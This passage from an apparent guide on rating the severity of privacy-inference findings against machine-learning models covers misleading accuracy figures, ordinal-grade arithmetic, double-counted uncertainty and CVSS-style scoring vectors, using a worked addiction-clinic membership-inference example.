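The easiest error to spot is rating a finding by the name of the attack. Every membership finding in a tracker then gets the same rating, whatever the data, as happened with the eight membership attacks that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored. A rater can correct this by deleting the attack's name from the report and checking whether the reasons for the rating still make sense.

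Average accuracy causes more trouble because it looks like a measurement. The clinic attack sounds close to useless when tested on equal numbers of patients and non-patients, where it is right 54% of the time. It sounds alarming among the 400,000 residents, where it is right 95.3% of the time, but answering "not a patient" for everybody would be right 95% of the time. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with a prior of 10%, where always answering "non-member" is 90% accurate. Neither figure for the clinic shows that a flagged resident is 81% likely to be a patient.

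Their own metric only partly solves the problem. It takes the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart, treats them as equally likely, and divides the attacker's error rate with the system by the error rate without it. A result of 1 means no leakage, and 0 means the attacker is always right. The clinic's average rates give 0.92, which looks almost perfectly safe. Although the metric uses the worst pair of secrets, the score is this high because it averages over the answers, and most patients are never flagged.

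A finding without a baseline is usually a single percentage, such as "judges recognized 60% of the faces", and it normally looks worse than it is. But a poor average can also hide a real leak. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) reports that attribute inference attacks usually do worse than filling in the missing value from similar records, which makes the threat seem smaller, but that vulnerability differs between groups in the data. A rater should therefore compare the attack with the baseline within each group before closing a finding as None.

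Home-made risk matrices often multiply ordinal grades. Suppose a team grades harm and certainty from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A severe but doubtful finding scores 3 × 1 = 3, and a moderate, fairly certain one scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the team renumbers its harm grades 1, 2 and 5, the first finding scores 5 and ranks above the second, even though neither finding has changed and the grades are in the same order. The procedure uses a lookup table so that renumbering the grades can't change the ranking, though people can still dispute individual cells.

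CVSS also does arithmetic on grades, but FIRST fitted the numbers to expert judgements. NIST (2022) then evaluated how well the version 3 equation matches its maintainers' opinions. Formulas that teams devise themselves are rarely tested this way.

Counting uncertainty twice is harder to notice because each adjustment seems reasonable. A rater starts the clinic finding at 7.5, with High confidentiality and Low complexity. The claim is only probable, so they lower confidentiality to Low, which gives 5.3. Then they raise attack complexity to High because the attack "doesn't always work", which gives 3.7, so a single doubt has lowered the score by 3.8 points. The same reason written beside two inputs is a sign of this mistake. The equivalent mistake in the procedure would be to call the stigma moderate because the claim might be false.

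### One band or a full profile

A single band leaves out a lot of detail. The clinic finding and the undercover officers' faces would both be rated High, but the first exposes about 1,600 patients through a model that probably needs retraining, while the exposure in the second might shrink if the company rounded its confidence scores. Saeidian and colleagues would keep more of this detail by treating leakage as a quantity that varies from output to output, so that a system's designers can decide for each application whether rare but very revealing outputs are acceptable.

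Assigning one band is practical because a team with 200 open findings can't compare 200 profiles every week, and bounty payments and repair deadlines need a clear trigger. Without an official band, each reader would weigh the inputs privately and probably differently. Microsoft (2023) said its AI classification was meant to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing impact.

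Security teams already have a compromise for ordinary flaws. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to provide "both the score and the scoring vector", a line of code that lists the choices behind the number. For the clinic finding, the line would include "AC:H" for High attack complexity and "C:L" for Low confidentiality impact. A reader who disagrees with the 3.7 can see that C:L is the value to dispute. An inference finding can carry a similar line:

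This case rates high because being in the training data reveals that a person attended an addiction clinic. The attack identifies 8% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, so with a 5% prior probability of membership, a flagged person is 81% likely to be a member. The attack would correctly identify about 1,600 patients and make about 380 false claims, and no upper limit applies.

The band is good enough for deciding which finding somebody opens first, but the objection holds for any other decision. Whether to publish the weights, notify patients or retrain the model depends on the details, and two findings in the same band can need opposite answers. If the tracking software stores only the band, the rater can put the rest of the line in the finding's title.
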